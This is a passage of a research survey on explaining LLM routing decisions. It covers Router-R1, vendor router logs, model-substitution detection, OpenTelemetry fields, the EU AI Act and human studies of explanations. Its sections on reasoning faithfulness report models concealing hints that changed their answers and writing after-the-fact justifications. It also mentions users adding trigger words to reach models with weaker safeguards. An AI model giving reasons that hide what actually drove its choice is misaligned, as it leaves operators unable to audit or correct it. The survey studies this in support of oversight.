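A system can also require the router to explain each choice before making it. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) trains small language models as routers that answer questions by consulting six larger models. Before each call, the router must explain in writing why it needs outside information and which model best suits the question. It then sends a query to its chosen model, reads the reply, and either consults another model or answers. In the paper's main tests, the better of two versions gave exactly the right answer to 41.6% of questions, averaged over seven datasets, compared with 33.8% for always consulting the largest model.

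The written reason comes before the choice, so it can affect the choice, which a reason added afterwards cannot. But the training gives the router no incentive to make the reason true. It rewards the router as follows:

reward = format + (1 − α) × correctness + α × economy

Format is −1 if the output breaks the required layout and 0 otherwise. Correctness is 1 for an exactly right answer, and economy is higher when the router uses expensive models less. In the main experiments, α was 0, so economy did not affect the reward. A router that wrote "Mixtral knows geography best", called Mixtral and answered correctly got a reward of 1, whether or not the stated reason had influenced its choice.

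Such habits are likely, because Zhang and colleagues intend the written descriptions of the six models only as a starting point. During training, the router learns from experience which models help. This knowledge is stored in its weights, but the router may still cite the descriptions when it explains its choices. When the researchers added two unfamiliar models with descriptions, the router answered 926 of 2,000 questions correctly, up from 915. They take this as a sign that it reasons from descriptions. A better test would be to swap two models' descriptions and see whether the router's choices swap too.

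Other trained systems choose by learned weights without writing any reasons. Arya and Jain mention three: Puppeteer picks agents as the task develops, Uno-Orchestra learns to delegate under a penalty for cost, and Fugu-Ultra writes out a whole workflow at the start. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) gives the formula for a router of this kind. At each step, the probability of choosing model i is

P(i) = exp(u · mᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(u · mⱼ)

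where u is a list of numbers representing the job so far and the role the router needs to fill, mᵢ is a list representing model i, and the sum runs over all the models in the pool. The calculation can go into a log, along with the runner-up and its probability. However, the individual numbers have no names, so the log wouldn't tell an engineer whether the router had responded to difficulty, subject or cost. The router also draws a model at random according to these probabilities, so the same state can lead to different choices. A faithful account of a choice with a probability of 0.40 has to include luck.

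### How often models disclose what influenced them

Most research on whether written reasoning is faithful uses exam questions. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues (not the FrugalGPT group), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

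Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The increase is therefore not evidence that models have become more honest about their reasons.

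Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Delegation involves similar influences. A lead that has used one worker twice in a job may pick the same worker again for consistency, but give the worker's skill at arithmetic as the reason.

In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking (the text they produce before answering) but in only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its thinking and never in its answers. An operator who logs only the final message or the brief to the worker could therefore miss most such admissions.

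These models are older than the leads in Arya and Jain's trials, and none of them was delegating work. Hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions without them, though less of it in models trained to think before answering. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and their reasons for using tools may also be justifications made up after the fact.

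Disclosure tests detect only omissions. A lead agent may mention a worker's price even if the price had no effect on its choice. Testing for an effect requires changing the price and checking whether the choice changes.

### Testing a stated reason for delegating

No published study appears to have tested whether a lead agent's stated reason for picking a worker determined its choice. The closest is Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*. Rastogi gave small language models a question and short profiles of several candidates, such as films, and asked each model to pick one and say what was missing from the profile of one it rejected. He then asked again after adding either a sentence that supplied the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

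In 387 cases with three models, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26), so the stated reason apparently had some influence. But the difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with the original three when they had six candidates instead of four. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. A researcher who didn't test irrelevant edits could have mistaken this effect for faithfulness.

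About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Operators could look for the same error in delegation logs without running an experiment. For example, if a lead rejects a worker for lacking database access, a program can check the worker's list of tools.

An operator can run a similar experiment on delegation with ordinary logs. The operator saves the lead's full context just before a hand-off, including the workers' prices and descriptions, and asks the lead for a reason and a choice. The operator then replays that step with one change, such as quadrupling the chosen worker's price, and compares the new choice and reason with the originals.

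| | New reason cites the price | New reason omits the price |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changes | Consistent with a faithful reason | Price mattered, and the reason hides it |
| Choice stays the same | Price was not enough to change the choice | No sign that price mattered |

Several controls are necessary. Replaying the step unchanged shows how often the choice varies by chance. An irrelevant edit of the same length shows how often the choice changes after any edit, and reordering the workers tests whether the lead favors the first one listed. To test reasons about ability, the operator can add the skill that the lead said a rejected worker lacked. If the choice changes in 10% of unchanged replays and 30% of edited ones, about 62 hand-offs per condition are enough to detect the difference (5% significance, 80% power). Five conditions would take 310 replays, which would cost about $37 at 12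 cents per step on GPT-6.2 Astra, and no worker would have to run.

For partial routing, an engineer could change a single tier, such as switching verification from "delegate" to "keep", and run the same applications again with the other eight tiers unchanged. If the lead takes as many verification steps as before, the tier did not determine who did the testing. This requires complete builds, so it costs more, about $20 for 30 builds at ViBench prices.

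Comparing the tiers with existing logs takes even less work. Arya and Jain's annotator already labels steps by subtask, and when it labeled one log again, 98.7% of the labels matched. Applied to delegated runs, it could measure the share of each subtask's steps that the worker took. Checks on returned work would need their own label. Otherwise, a lead that checks the work as instructed would appear to have ignored the verification tier. The comparison would be least reliable for client-side scripting, because the steps grouped under that subtask changed considerably when the annotator started again from scratch.

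## What operators of deployed routers can see

Checking a router's stated reasons requires a record of what the router did. Most commercial routers show customers only the name of the model that answered. Two open-source routers also log reasons.

### Six routers compared

The code editor Cursor and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot choose models for programmers. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock are cloud services that route requests from customers' own programs. NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard and the vLLM Semantic Router, which comes from an open-source project for running language models, are free software that companies can run themselves. The table is based on the makers' documentation, and "none" means the documentation describes no such feature.

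| Router | Names the model that ran | Shows alternatives and scores | Gives a reason | Allows an override | Lets a decision be replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Router | Off by default; administrators can turn it on | None | None | Pick a model by hand, unless an administrator has locked the menu | None |
| GitHub Copilot Auto | Yes | None | None | Pick a model by hand | None |
| Azure model router | Yes | None | None | Restrict the pool or call a model directly | None |
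| Bedrock prompt routing | Yes | None | Only the threshold that the customer set | Choose the two models and the threshold | None |
| NeMo Switchyard | Yes | Candidates, in the configuration file | Yes | Use a route with one fixed model | Whole benchmark runs only |
| vLLM Semantic Router | Yes | Evidence behind the matched rule | Yes | Edit the rules | Stored records and dry runs |

Cursor recommends hiding the chosen model's name so that people judge results on their merits. This makes more sense for programmers, whose reactions Cursor uses to train the router, than for the people who pay. According to Cursor's help page, every mode bills at the list price of the chosen model, so by default the price of a reply depends on a model that isn't named in it.

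Cursor's router calculates scores that it could show. *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (O'Keefe and Volkov) describes a predictor called Compass, which gives each turn of a conversation a complexity score between 0 and 1. The router compares the score with a threshold and sends the turn either to Grok, a cheap model, or to whichever frontier model suits that kind of work.

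These scores would need explaining, though. Compass learns to predict whether the user will be satisfied, and raising the threshold sends more turns to the expensive models, so a high "complexity" score seems to mean an easy turn. The choice among frontier models also depends on a budget. A model qualifies for a kind of work only if Cursor is roughly 75% confident that it beats the cheap model at that work. An optimiser then picks the mix of models with the largest expected gain across all traffic at the permitted average cost. The choice of model for a debugging request therefore depends partly on what other users are asking for, so "best at debugging" would not fully explain it.

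Copilot chooses a model using one system that tracks which models are available and another that rates how complex the task is, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*. A programmer can see the chosen model by hovering over a reply in the chat window. But if it is a small model, the programmer can't tell whether Copilot chose it because it rated the task as easy or because the larger models were busy. Picking a model by hand might help if the task was rated as easy, while waiting might help if the larger models were busy.

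Azure's router returns the model's name with each response, and administrators can chart how much traffic each model receives. Microsoft's troubleshooting table lists "unexpected model selection" as an issue, but gives the cause as the routing logic selecting a different model than expected, which only restates the problem. Other parts of the documentation give some actual causes. The router can choose a Claude model only if the customer has deployed it separately, and agents that use the Azure agent service's tools get only OpenAI models. An operator might therefore examine a request to find out why the router didn't choose Claude, even though Claude wasn't available to it.

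On Bedrock, the customer picks two models from one family and makes one the default. The router predicts the quality of both models' answers and uses the other model only if its predicted quality is higher by a set margin. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* illustrates a 10% margin with a default model whose quality is 10%. The other model might then need to reach 11% or 20%, because the example doesn't make clear whether the margin is relative or absolute. Customers could work this out from the router's predictions, but they don't get them. The router's trace, as defined in AWS's *PromptRouterTrace*, has a single optional field, the identifier of the model that ran.

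### Routers that record reasons

The vLLM router applies rules that the operator writes. It first collects signals from a request, such as its keywords, subject, length and use of tools, then combines them into named levels, such as "support_escalated" (vLLM, 2026). A rule matches the level, and an algorithm picks one of the models listed under that rule. The stored record shows which signals fired, the resulting level and the rule that matched. Operators can also do a dry run with a test prompt to see the same steps.

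Readable rules make some mistakes easy to find. vLLM's example calculates difficulty as 0.18 times the request's similarity to technical support, plus 0.18 if the request is long, and escalates at a total of 0.45. If neither input can exceed 1, the total can't exceed 0.36, so no request would be escalated. The example was probably shortened for publication. In a real policy, operators would see the same mistake in the log as a rule that never matched.

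A router in an agentic workflow may choose a model for reasons unrelated to the subtask. vLLM's router can keep the same model while a tool is in use, because the tool's result should normally go back to the model that called it. It also accounts for the extra computation needed to move a long conversation to a model that hasn't processed it yet. GitHub reports that switching models mid-session raised costs without much improvement in quality. vLLM records why a session stayed with its model or switched. Without that record, an engineer who saw an expensive model writing a simple summary might wrongly conclude that the router had classified the summary as difficult.

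Switchyard's server records the selected model, the rationale, the tokens used, the delay and the outcome of each call, according to NVIDIA. One of its routers chooses a model based on what the agent has been doing. Severe errors or prolonged exploration move the next turn to the stronger model, while steady editing favours the cheaper one. An engineer can compare these reasons with the agent's log. When the signals are inconclusive, the router can use a language model as a judge, and any reason that model writes needs the same testing as a lead agent's. Classmethod's *I tried NVIDIA's new LLM routing infrastructure NeMo Switchyard* lists Switchyard as version 0.1.0, with the status "Alpha".

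Explaining routing in Claude Code means explaining both why the lead model handed work to a subagent and why that subagent used a particular model. A configuration file often determines the subagent's model. Developers can name a model there or, as Anthropic describes, have the subagent inherit the lead's. They can also force one model onto every subagent. Some built-in subagents have a fixed model, such as Haiku for questions about Claude Code itself, while Anthropic's catch-all subagent follows a general order of preference. Anyone can look up these settings, but they don't explain why the lead delegated the work.

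### What the vendors claim

Vendors publish more about savings than about individual routing choices. O'Keefe and Volkov claim that Cursor's most capable mode satisfies users better than Claude Fable does, at 68% lower cost. They infer satisfaction from what users do next, counting a new task as success and a correction as failure. A user who accepts code with a hidden bug and starts a new task counts as satisfied. GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) claims token savings with no loss of quality, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing* claims up to 30% lower cost without compromising accuracy.

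NVIDIA's figures are more informative because they include losses in accuracy as well as savings. The software company LangChain ran 145 agent tasks five times each and cut costs by 74% compared with using only a frontier model, but lost about six points of accuracy. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, saved about 28% and lost 2.8 points. Both companies are NVIDIA's partners, so these are not independent tests.

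Microsoft says that its router pays for frontier-level capability only when a prompt needs it. Wang and colleagues audited routers, including Azure's, and found only weak signs of this. InfoQ (2026) notes that Microsoft's router announcement gave no figures for accuracy, cost or delay. Microsoft advises customers to run their own comparison on at least 100 prompts. If a judge compares two answers to each of 100 prompts, the margin of error on the win rate is about 10 percentage points, so this test could easily miss a small drop in quality.

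### A minimum log entry

Suppose the hypothetical support-desk router picks model B for a refund request, but B's provider has an outage and model C answers instead. A useful log entry would contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Subtask | Refund calculation, step 4 of 6, with the ticket number |
| Requested model | "support-router" |
| Candidates and scores | A 0.68, B 0.79, C 0.66 |
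| Settings | Arithmetic 0.6, writing 0.4, price list of 1 December |
| Router version | Version number and a fingerprint of the configuration |
| Selected model | B |
| Fallback | B timed out; the backup list names C |
| Responding model | C, as reported by its provider |
| Outcome | A colleague corrected the amount |

If the log held only C's name, an engineer might conclude that the router had rated C highest, when C had the lowest score. The scores show that B scored highest and that A would have been the better substitute, so the engineer should correct the backup list rather than the router.

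The word "fallback" needs a definition in the log because vendors use it differently. On Bedrock, it means the default model, which answers whenever the other model isn't sufficiently better. On Azure, failover means replacing an unavailable model. Azure's response names the model that answered, but operators can't tell from the name whether it was the router's first choice or a replacement.

A version number alone may not identify the models a router can choose from. In Microsoft's documentation from June 2026, the pool for the router version dated 18 November 2025 includes GPT-5.5, dated 24 April 2026. In its catalogue, Microsoft has since announced the addition of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. An entry that listed only "version 2025-11-18" would not show whether a newer model was considered and rejected or was not yet in the pool. A fingerprint (a short code calculated from a file's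 contents) helps when the operator controls the configuration. Switchyard saves one for each benchmark run, along with its version number and a copy of the configuration with the secrets removed.

To reproduce a choice, an engineer also needs the text the router received, which may differ from the prompt. The classifier in Switchcraft accepts at most 512 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues fill that space with the latest user message, then a shortened list of tools, then as many earlier messages as fit. If the contract clause that makes a refund difficult is in an early message, the router may never have received it. Saving this input would let the engineer check, and would take much less space than saving the whole conversation.

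A log of routing decisions is fairly easy to build. Bernstein, a small open-source tool, writes one line per decision, with the chosen model, the alternatives with a score and a reason for each, and the identifier of any earlier decision that led to this one. The identifier is especially useful in an agentic workflow because it lets an engineer trace, for example, a bad refund back to the decision that created the refund step.

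### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It breaks a job into spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to a database or a language model. If every program in a workflow uses the same field names, an engineer can follow a job through all of them.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that responded, but it recommends using the requested model in each span's name. At a support desk with a router, every span could therefore be named "chat support-router", and an engineer would have to open each one to find out which model answered.

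These spans describe a call to a model, but the router compares candidates before that call. Recording the scores, settings and runner-up therefore requires router-specific fields. vLLM's *Distributed Tracing with OpenTelemetry* describes the spans that its router adds for classifying and routing a request. Other vendors may name the same things differently, which makes routers harder to compare.

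The conventions are also still changing. The page for model calls has the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI fields to a separate repository. A team that builds dashboards on the conventions should record which version it uses.

### Why a log may name the wrong model

Software can write a name into the "model" field without checking which model ran. In *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name*, Zairi (January 2026) reported that one of Azure's two interfaces returned "gpt-5-01", a label the customer had chosen, while the other returned "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A Microsoft moderator replied that this was intentional and that the response had no other field for the underlying model. The deployment in question did not use a router. A separate Microsoft page states that the field always returns the model that handled the request, and gives an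 example in which GPT-4.1 nano answered a routed request. Microsoft may have changed the behaviour, or it may differ between deployments with and without a router. An operator can check what the field returns by sending a request to a deployment whose model is known.

The agent's own software can also replace the model's name. According to NVIDIA's *Switchyard*, some programs overwrite the model field with the name in their configuration, which is the router's name if they call a router. NVIDIA recommends reading the model's name from the captured response to each call.

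Even an unaltered model name can be an alias. A copy of a vLLM guide for AMD hardware describes a demonstration in which one Qwen model answers under several names, including "google/gemini-3.1-pro", and the replay records show the alias. This is convenient for testing routing rules on one machine, but a reader who didn't know about the aliases would think Google's model had answered.

The program agentgateway, which can sit between an agent and the vLLM router, may return a stored answer to a similar earlier question without running any model. The log should mark such answers, because their delay and cost don't reflect the performance or price of the model named. According to vLLM's *VSR Decision Tracking Headers*, early versions of its router attached routing details to a response only if the request had succeeded and the answer was not a stored one. Engineers would therefore have had no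 routing details for failed requests, which they are most likely to investigate.

Logging can fail too. A fault in how vLLM wrote replay records to a database, fixed in the June 2026 release, could leave the dashboard's figures empty without warning. As a simple safeguard, operators can compare the number of log entries with the number of requests every day.

Users have also noticed changes of model before a company explained them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switcher to choose between faster and more thorough models. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the switcher had been broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Because users could judge only the answers, many blamed the new model for what was partly a routing fault.

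Early in 2026, programmers who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex reported that an older model was answering some of their requests. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent said that requests that looked like a cybersecurity risk could go to GPT-5.2 instead, and that the company was still improving its in-product notices. For these users, the clearest sign of rerouting would have been a difference between the model they requested and the one that responded. Developers who configure the fallback on Claude Fable 5.2 themselves know that it exists, but they still need a log entry each time it is used.

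A provider could also report one model and run another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways for customers to detect this from outside. They compared benchmark scores, statistical tests on the text of the answers, and the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. Tests based on text alone worked poorly when the provider used a compressed version of the reported model or substituted another model for only some requests. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many providers do not release them. Cai and colleagues also considered secure hardware that can certify which software ran, but this would require the provider's cooperation.

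*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, used a statistical test to compare answers from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with answers from the published models. Eleven endpoints differed. That does not prove fraud, since compression or different software settings can also change the answers. The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which customers don't have for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. It also needs many answers, so it can't identify which model calculated one customer's refund.

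### Storage, privacy and gaming

The numbers behind routing choices take up little space. At about one kilobyte per step, a million six-step jobs would produce 6 gigabytes of logs. Keeping a 10,000-token prompt for every step would add roughly 240 gigabytes, and the prompts would contain customers' names, contracts and complaints.

Several designers therefore leave prompts out of their logs. Microsoft says that its router analyses prompts but does not store them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any software that captures prompts to let users turn capture off, partly for privacy. The replay feature that vLLM (2026) introduced in January omits prompts by default. If the operator chooses to include them, it keeps only the first 4,096 bytes. At about four bytes per token, that is about half of the 2,000 tokens the support desk's diagnosis step reads, so an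 engineer could not rerun the routing choice from the log.

A log entry can reveal sensitive information about a customer even after the prompt is removed. For example, it may link a ticket number to vLLM's signals, which include health as a subject, personal data in the text, and signs that the user is dissatisfied. Operators could reasonably keep scores and settings for months, keep full prompts for a few days, and restrict access to both.

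vLLM's published example of a replay record shows what the prompt adds. The router sent "Calculate 2+2" to a model with high reasoning effort, and the record lists "calculate" and "equation" as matched keywords. "Equation" does not appear in the request. The record is probably invented for illustration, but in a real log, only someone with the prompt could have noticed the mismatch.

Explanations can also help people manipulate the router. If users learn that the word "urgent" leads to the expensive model, some will add it to every request. Kassem and colleagues' tests with added words suggest that such tricks can work. An attacker could use the same knowledge to reach a model with weaker safeguards.

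This is a good reason to withhold rules and thresholds from the public, but not from the operator, who pays for the requests and is responsible for the results. The operator could tell a customer who received a wrong refund which model calculated it without revealing which words would have changed the choice of model. Inside a company, users and operators can overlap, because the programmers who use a coding agent may also read its logs. In that case, the operator can look for sudden increases in the use of a keyword and replace rules that are too easy to trigger.

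### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It would not normally require them for a router at an ordinary support desk. Under a 2026 amendment, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

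Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 13 requires instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its output and, where relevant, its logs. Neither article mentions routers, candidate models or scores. If a recruitment tool splits applications between two models, though, its provider could hardly investigate unequal treatment without knowing which model assessed which applicant. The log should therefore probably record which model responded, but the case for recording the second-ranked model's score is weaker.

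The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant could expect to learn which qualifications counted, but not necessarily why a router chose one model over another. The separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system does not require naming the model.

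Providers and users of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. By default, vLLM's router holds 200 records per rule in memory, so if a rule matched 1,000 requests a day, new records would overwrite each old one in under five hours. The router can write to a permanent database instead, but the operator has to turn that on.

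## Whether explanations help the people who run these systems

Even a complete log won't help an engineer who misreads it. Okamoto and colleagues claim that developers can use Topaz's explanations to audit the router and tune its trade-off between cost and quality. Štorek and colleagues suggest that users can explore what-if changes to a query's concepts. But no published experiment appears to have had developers use a routing explanation to find a fault or set a budget.

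Related work on routing does not test whether explanations help the people who run these systems. On RouteJudge, the platform from Lai and colleagues, users say which of two models' answers they prefer. The platform treats every router as a black box, so the votes don't show why a router chose a model. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* uses a mathematical game, rather than data from real users, to analyse how users rephrase a request or give up when the chosen model fails. The only human evidence is therefore indirect and comes from people who used explanations of other systems.

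### Explanations of other models

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, who have much in common with router operators. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values. Eleven data scientists then examined the model, five using SHAP and six using a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input.

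| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| A model built on 1994 data applied to the present | 10 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, yet participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Topaz's profiles seem to contain the same kind of fault, a default rating for two models, and an operator could accept it just as easily.

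In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, 97 saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others, but they found the explanations about as reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and considered the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, only 5.6% could accurately explain the score on a chart of a single prediction.

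People who used the additive model answered more questions correctly than people who used SHAP charts, which is some support for building routers whose scores are sums that people can read. However, every participant had an explanation tool, so the study shows how people misread explanations but not whether they would have done better without them.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which used either two features or eight, while others got no explanation.

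People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. When they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared.

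The better guesses suggest that a readable trace could help developers set budgets, because to choose a cost sensitivity they have to predict what the router will do at that setting. But the missed errors suggest that more numbers can make faults harder to find. With five models and six subtasks, Topaz logs a match score, a penalty and a total for each pairing, or 90 numbers in all, and a developer might easily overlook a wrong price among them.

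Explanations can also make people too willing to accept advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people worked on three datasets with an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

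Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the people alone and the human-AI team. Anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice then improves the results, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. A test of routing explanations could mislead in the same way if the router nearly always chose well.

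Asking developers whether they find explanations useful would not settle the question either. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025), 78% of practitioners found one kind of explanation of code completion informative, but only 53.6% agreed with the model's reasons. Low agreement does not make an explanation bad, because when a model makes a strange choice, an accurate explanation should include reasons that developers find strange.

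### Debugging agents from their logs

In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested people on a task closer to an operator's work. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates examined runs of coding agents. Half read raw logs, while the others used a debugger that presents a run as a conversation, shows every change to the code, and adds a one-sentence summary of each message by a language model.

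Participants had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the agents' software. They succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with the logs and 6 of 10 with the debugger, after the researchers excluded one person who already knew the agents. Average frustration was 5.4 out of 7 with the logs and 2.4 with the debugger. But on 14 questions about what another agent had done, median scores were similar, at 64% with the logs and 67% with the debugger.

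Hutter and Pradel report that the difference in finding bugs was statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives weaker evidence, with p about 0.24 for each bug separately and 0.07 for the two combined, even though the combined figure counts every participant twice. The result is encouraging, but a larger study could easily find a much smaller benefit.

One bug suggests how the debugger may have helped. The tool reported that an agent's edit had succeeded, but the debugger's code view showed that the edit never reached the code. A router's log can expose a similar mismatch by recording both the model the router selected and the model that ran. However, the debugger group had both the code view and the written summaries, so the study can't separate their effects.

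Ordinary agent logs may leave out the router. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides debugging into recording a run, tracing the failure to a step or component, and fixing it. The record it describes contains observations, reasoning steps and tool calls. With that record alone, an engineer might trace a wrong refund to the calculation step without learning that the router had given that step to a weak model.

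### How router operators differ

Operators usually know more about the system than the laypeople who priced apartments. Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Even so, one participant with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

Operators can also rerun a step, a check that doesn't depend on believing the explanation. Participants in the apartment experiments had to give estimates without being able to test the model. An engineer who doubts that model B should have handled a refund can run the same step on model A for a few cents and compare the amounts. The engineer needs to know the right amount and should repeat the run a few times, since a model's answers vary.

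An agentic workflow can produce too many routing choices for people to read every explanation. A support desk that handles 1,000 six-step tickets a day produces 6,000 routing choices. At 20 seconds each, reading one day's explanations would take about 33 hours. Developers will therefore mostly read explanations of steps that failed, and will need monthly counts to notice overspending on steps that succeeded.

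Over-reliance is therefore likely to take a different form in routing. Operators may have little reason to accept a single bad choice that they can easily test, but they may leave a bad setting in place for months because every explanation sounds reasonable. Scepticism alone may not prevent this. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer science researchers choose models, participants doubted leaderboards but kept consulting them, and they routinely reused a model once they found it satisfactory.

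### What different readers need

Researchers in human-centred explainability argue that an explanation should depend on who it is for and what they need to understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expect that a regulator examining a refused loan, a data scientist debugging a model and a manager making a business decision may need different approaches. Topaz applies this idea by offering local explanations for developers and global ones for product managers.

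| Reader | Question | Useful account |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with one failed refund | Did the router cause this, and what should I change? | Scores, runner-up, the text the router received, the model that ran, and a way to rerun the step |
| Manager with a monthly bill | Why did we spend more? | Spending by subtask and model, with the effects of volume, prices and routing separated |
| Auditor | Which model handled this case, and did the company follow its rules? | The full record, the settings in force at the time, and a list of anything withheld |

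Suppose the bill rises from $10,000 to $13,000. If the manager knows that $1,000 of the increase came from a 10% rise in tickets and $2,000 from a new router setting, they can decide whether the setting is worth keeping. Being told that "the router prioritised quality for complex work" would not help with that decision. The developer doesn't need either figure to fix a single refund.

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt", a short record of how a service handled one request, with a separate view for each audience. End users would see labels such as "fallback occurred". Developers would also see which model ran and whether the software had shortened the input. Administrators would see totals, such as how often fallbacks happened, and auditors would get the fullest record. Every receipt would mark hidden fields and give the reason for hiding them.

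Schmalbach illustrates the proposal with an invented company whose contract summary omits an important exception. The receipt rules out a fallback and shows that the model's name now points to a newer version than the one the company tested. This narrows the possible causes, but the engineers still have to rerun the old version to see whether the change matters.

By design, a receipt records facts about the route but doesn't explain it. It also leaves exact routing weights out of ordinary developer logs, although a company debugging its own router would need them. Schmalbach has not tested receipts with users and warns that vendors could turn them into "compliance theater" by publishing plenty of data while still routing badly.

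Separate accounts are also risky for readers who can't check them. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), practitioners described interpretability as a way to build trust between teams. Teams further from a model's development tended to accept the model's limitations more easily once they gained trust this way. That is useful if the account is right, but a manager who saw only Topaz's prose would have had no reason to question the mistaken sentence about Claude's logical reasoning.

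None of these studies compared fluent prose with a plain table, so fluency itself has not been shown to create unearned trust. Bansal and colleagues' results still make the risk serious enough to design for. The software should compute every reader's account from the same log and link each sentence to the numbers behind it. A manager who doubts a sentence can then forward it to a developer, who can check it in seconds.

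### An experiment with planted faults

In a direct test, four groups of developers would get the same support-desk agent with known routing faults. One group would also get the routing trace, another the written explanation, a third both, and the fourth neither. All four would see the job's inputs and outputs and the name of the model that ran at each step.

The faults should resemble real ones, such as a price three times too high, a default value in place of a missing skill score, a quality setting too low for refunds, or a fallback to the wrong model. In an equal number of cases, the router should be sound and the failure should have another cause, such as a missing step or a mistake by a good model. Some faults should only waste money, because developers need to find those too.

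A study should deliberately give a wrong reason in the written explanation in about a quarter of cases. Comparing these cases with the rest would show how often written explanations mislead people, and whether access to the trace helps prevent this. Every group should be able to rerun steps and change the same settings, since control can itself affect how much people rely on a model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) varies control and transparency separately in an online study of predictions.

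The main measures would be the share of faults that developers identify correctly, the share of sound choices that they wrongly blame, and the time they take. False alarms matter because an explanation might simply make people more suspicious. A standard measure of how well people tell the two kinds of case apart is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A group that finds 60% of the faults and wrongly blames the router in 20% of the sound cases has a d′ of about 1.1. A group with rates of 80% and 40% has the same d′. The second group finds more faults, but only because it blames the router more readily.

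Developers should also propose a fix, which the researchers would apply and test. For budgets, each developer would choose a cost sensitivity to keep next month's bill below a given sum without making refunds less accurate. The researchers would then run the agent at that setting and measure the cost and the share of correct refunds.

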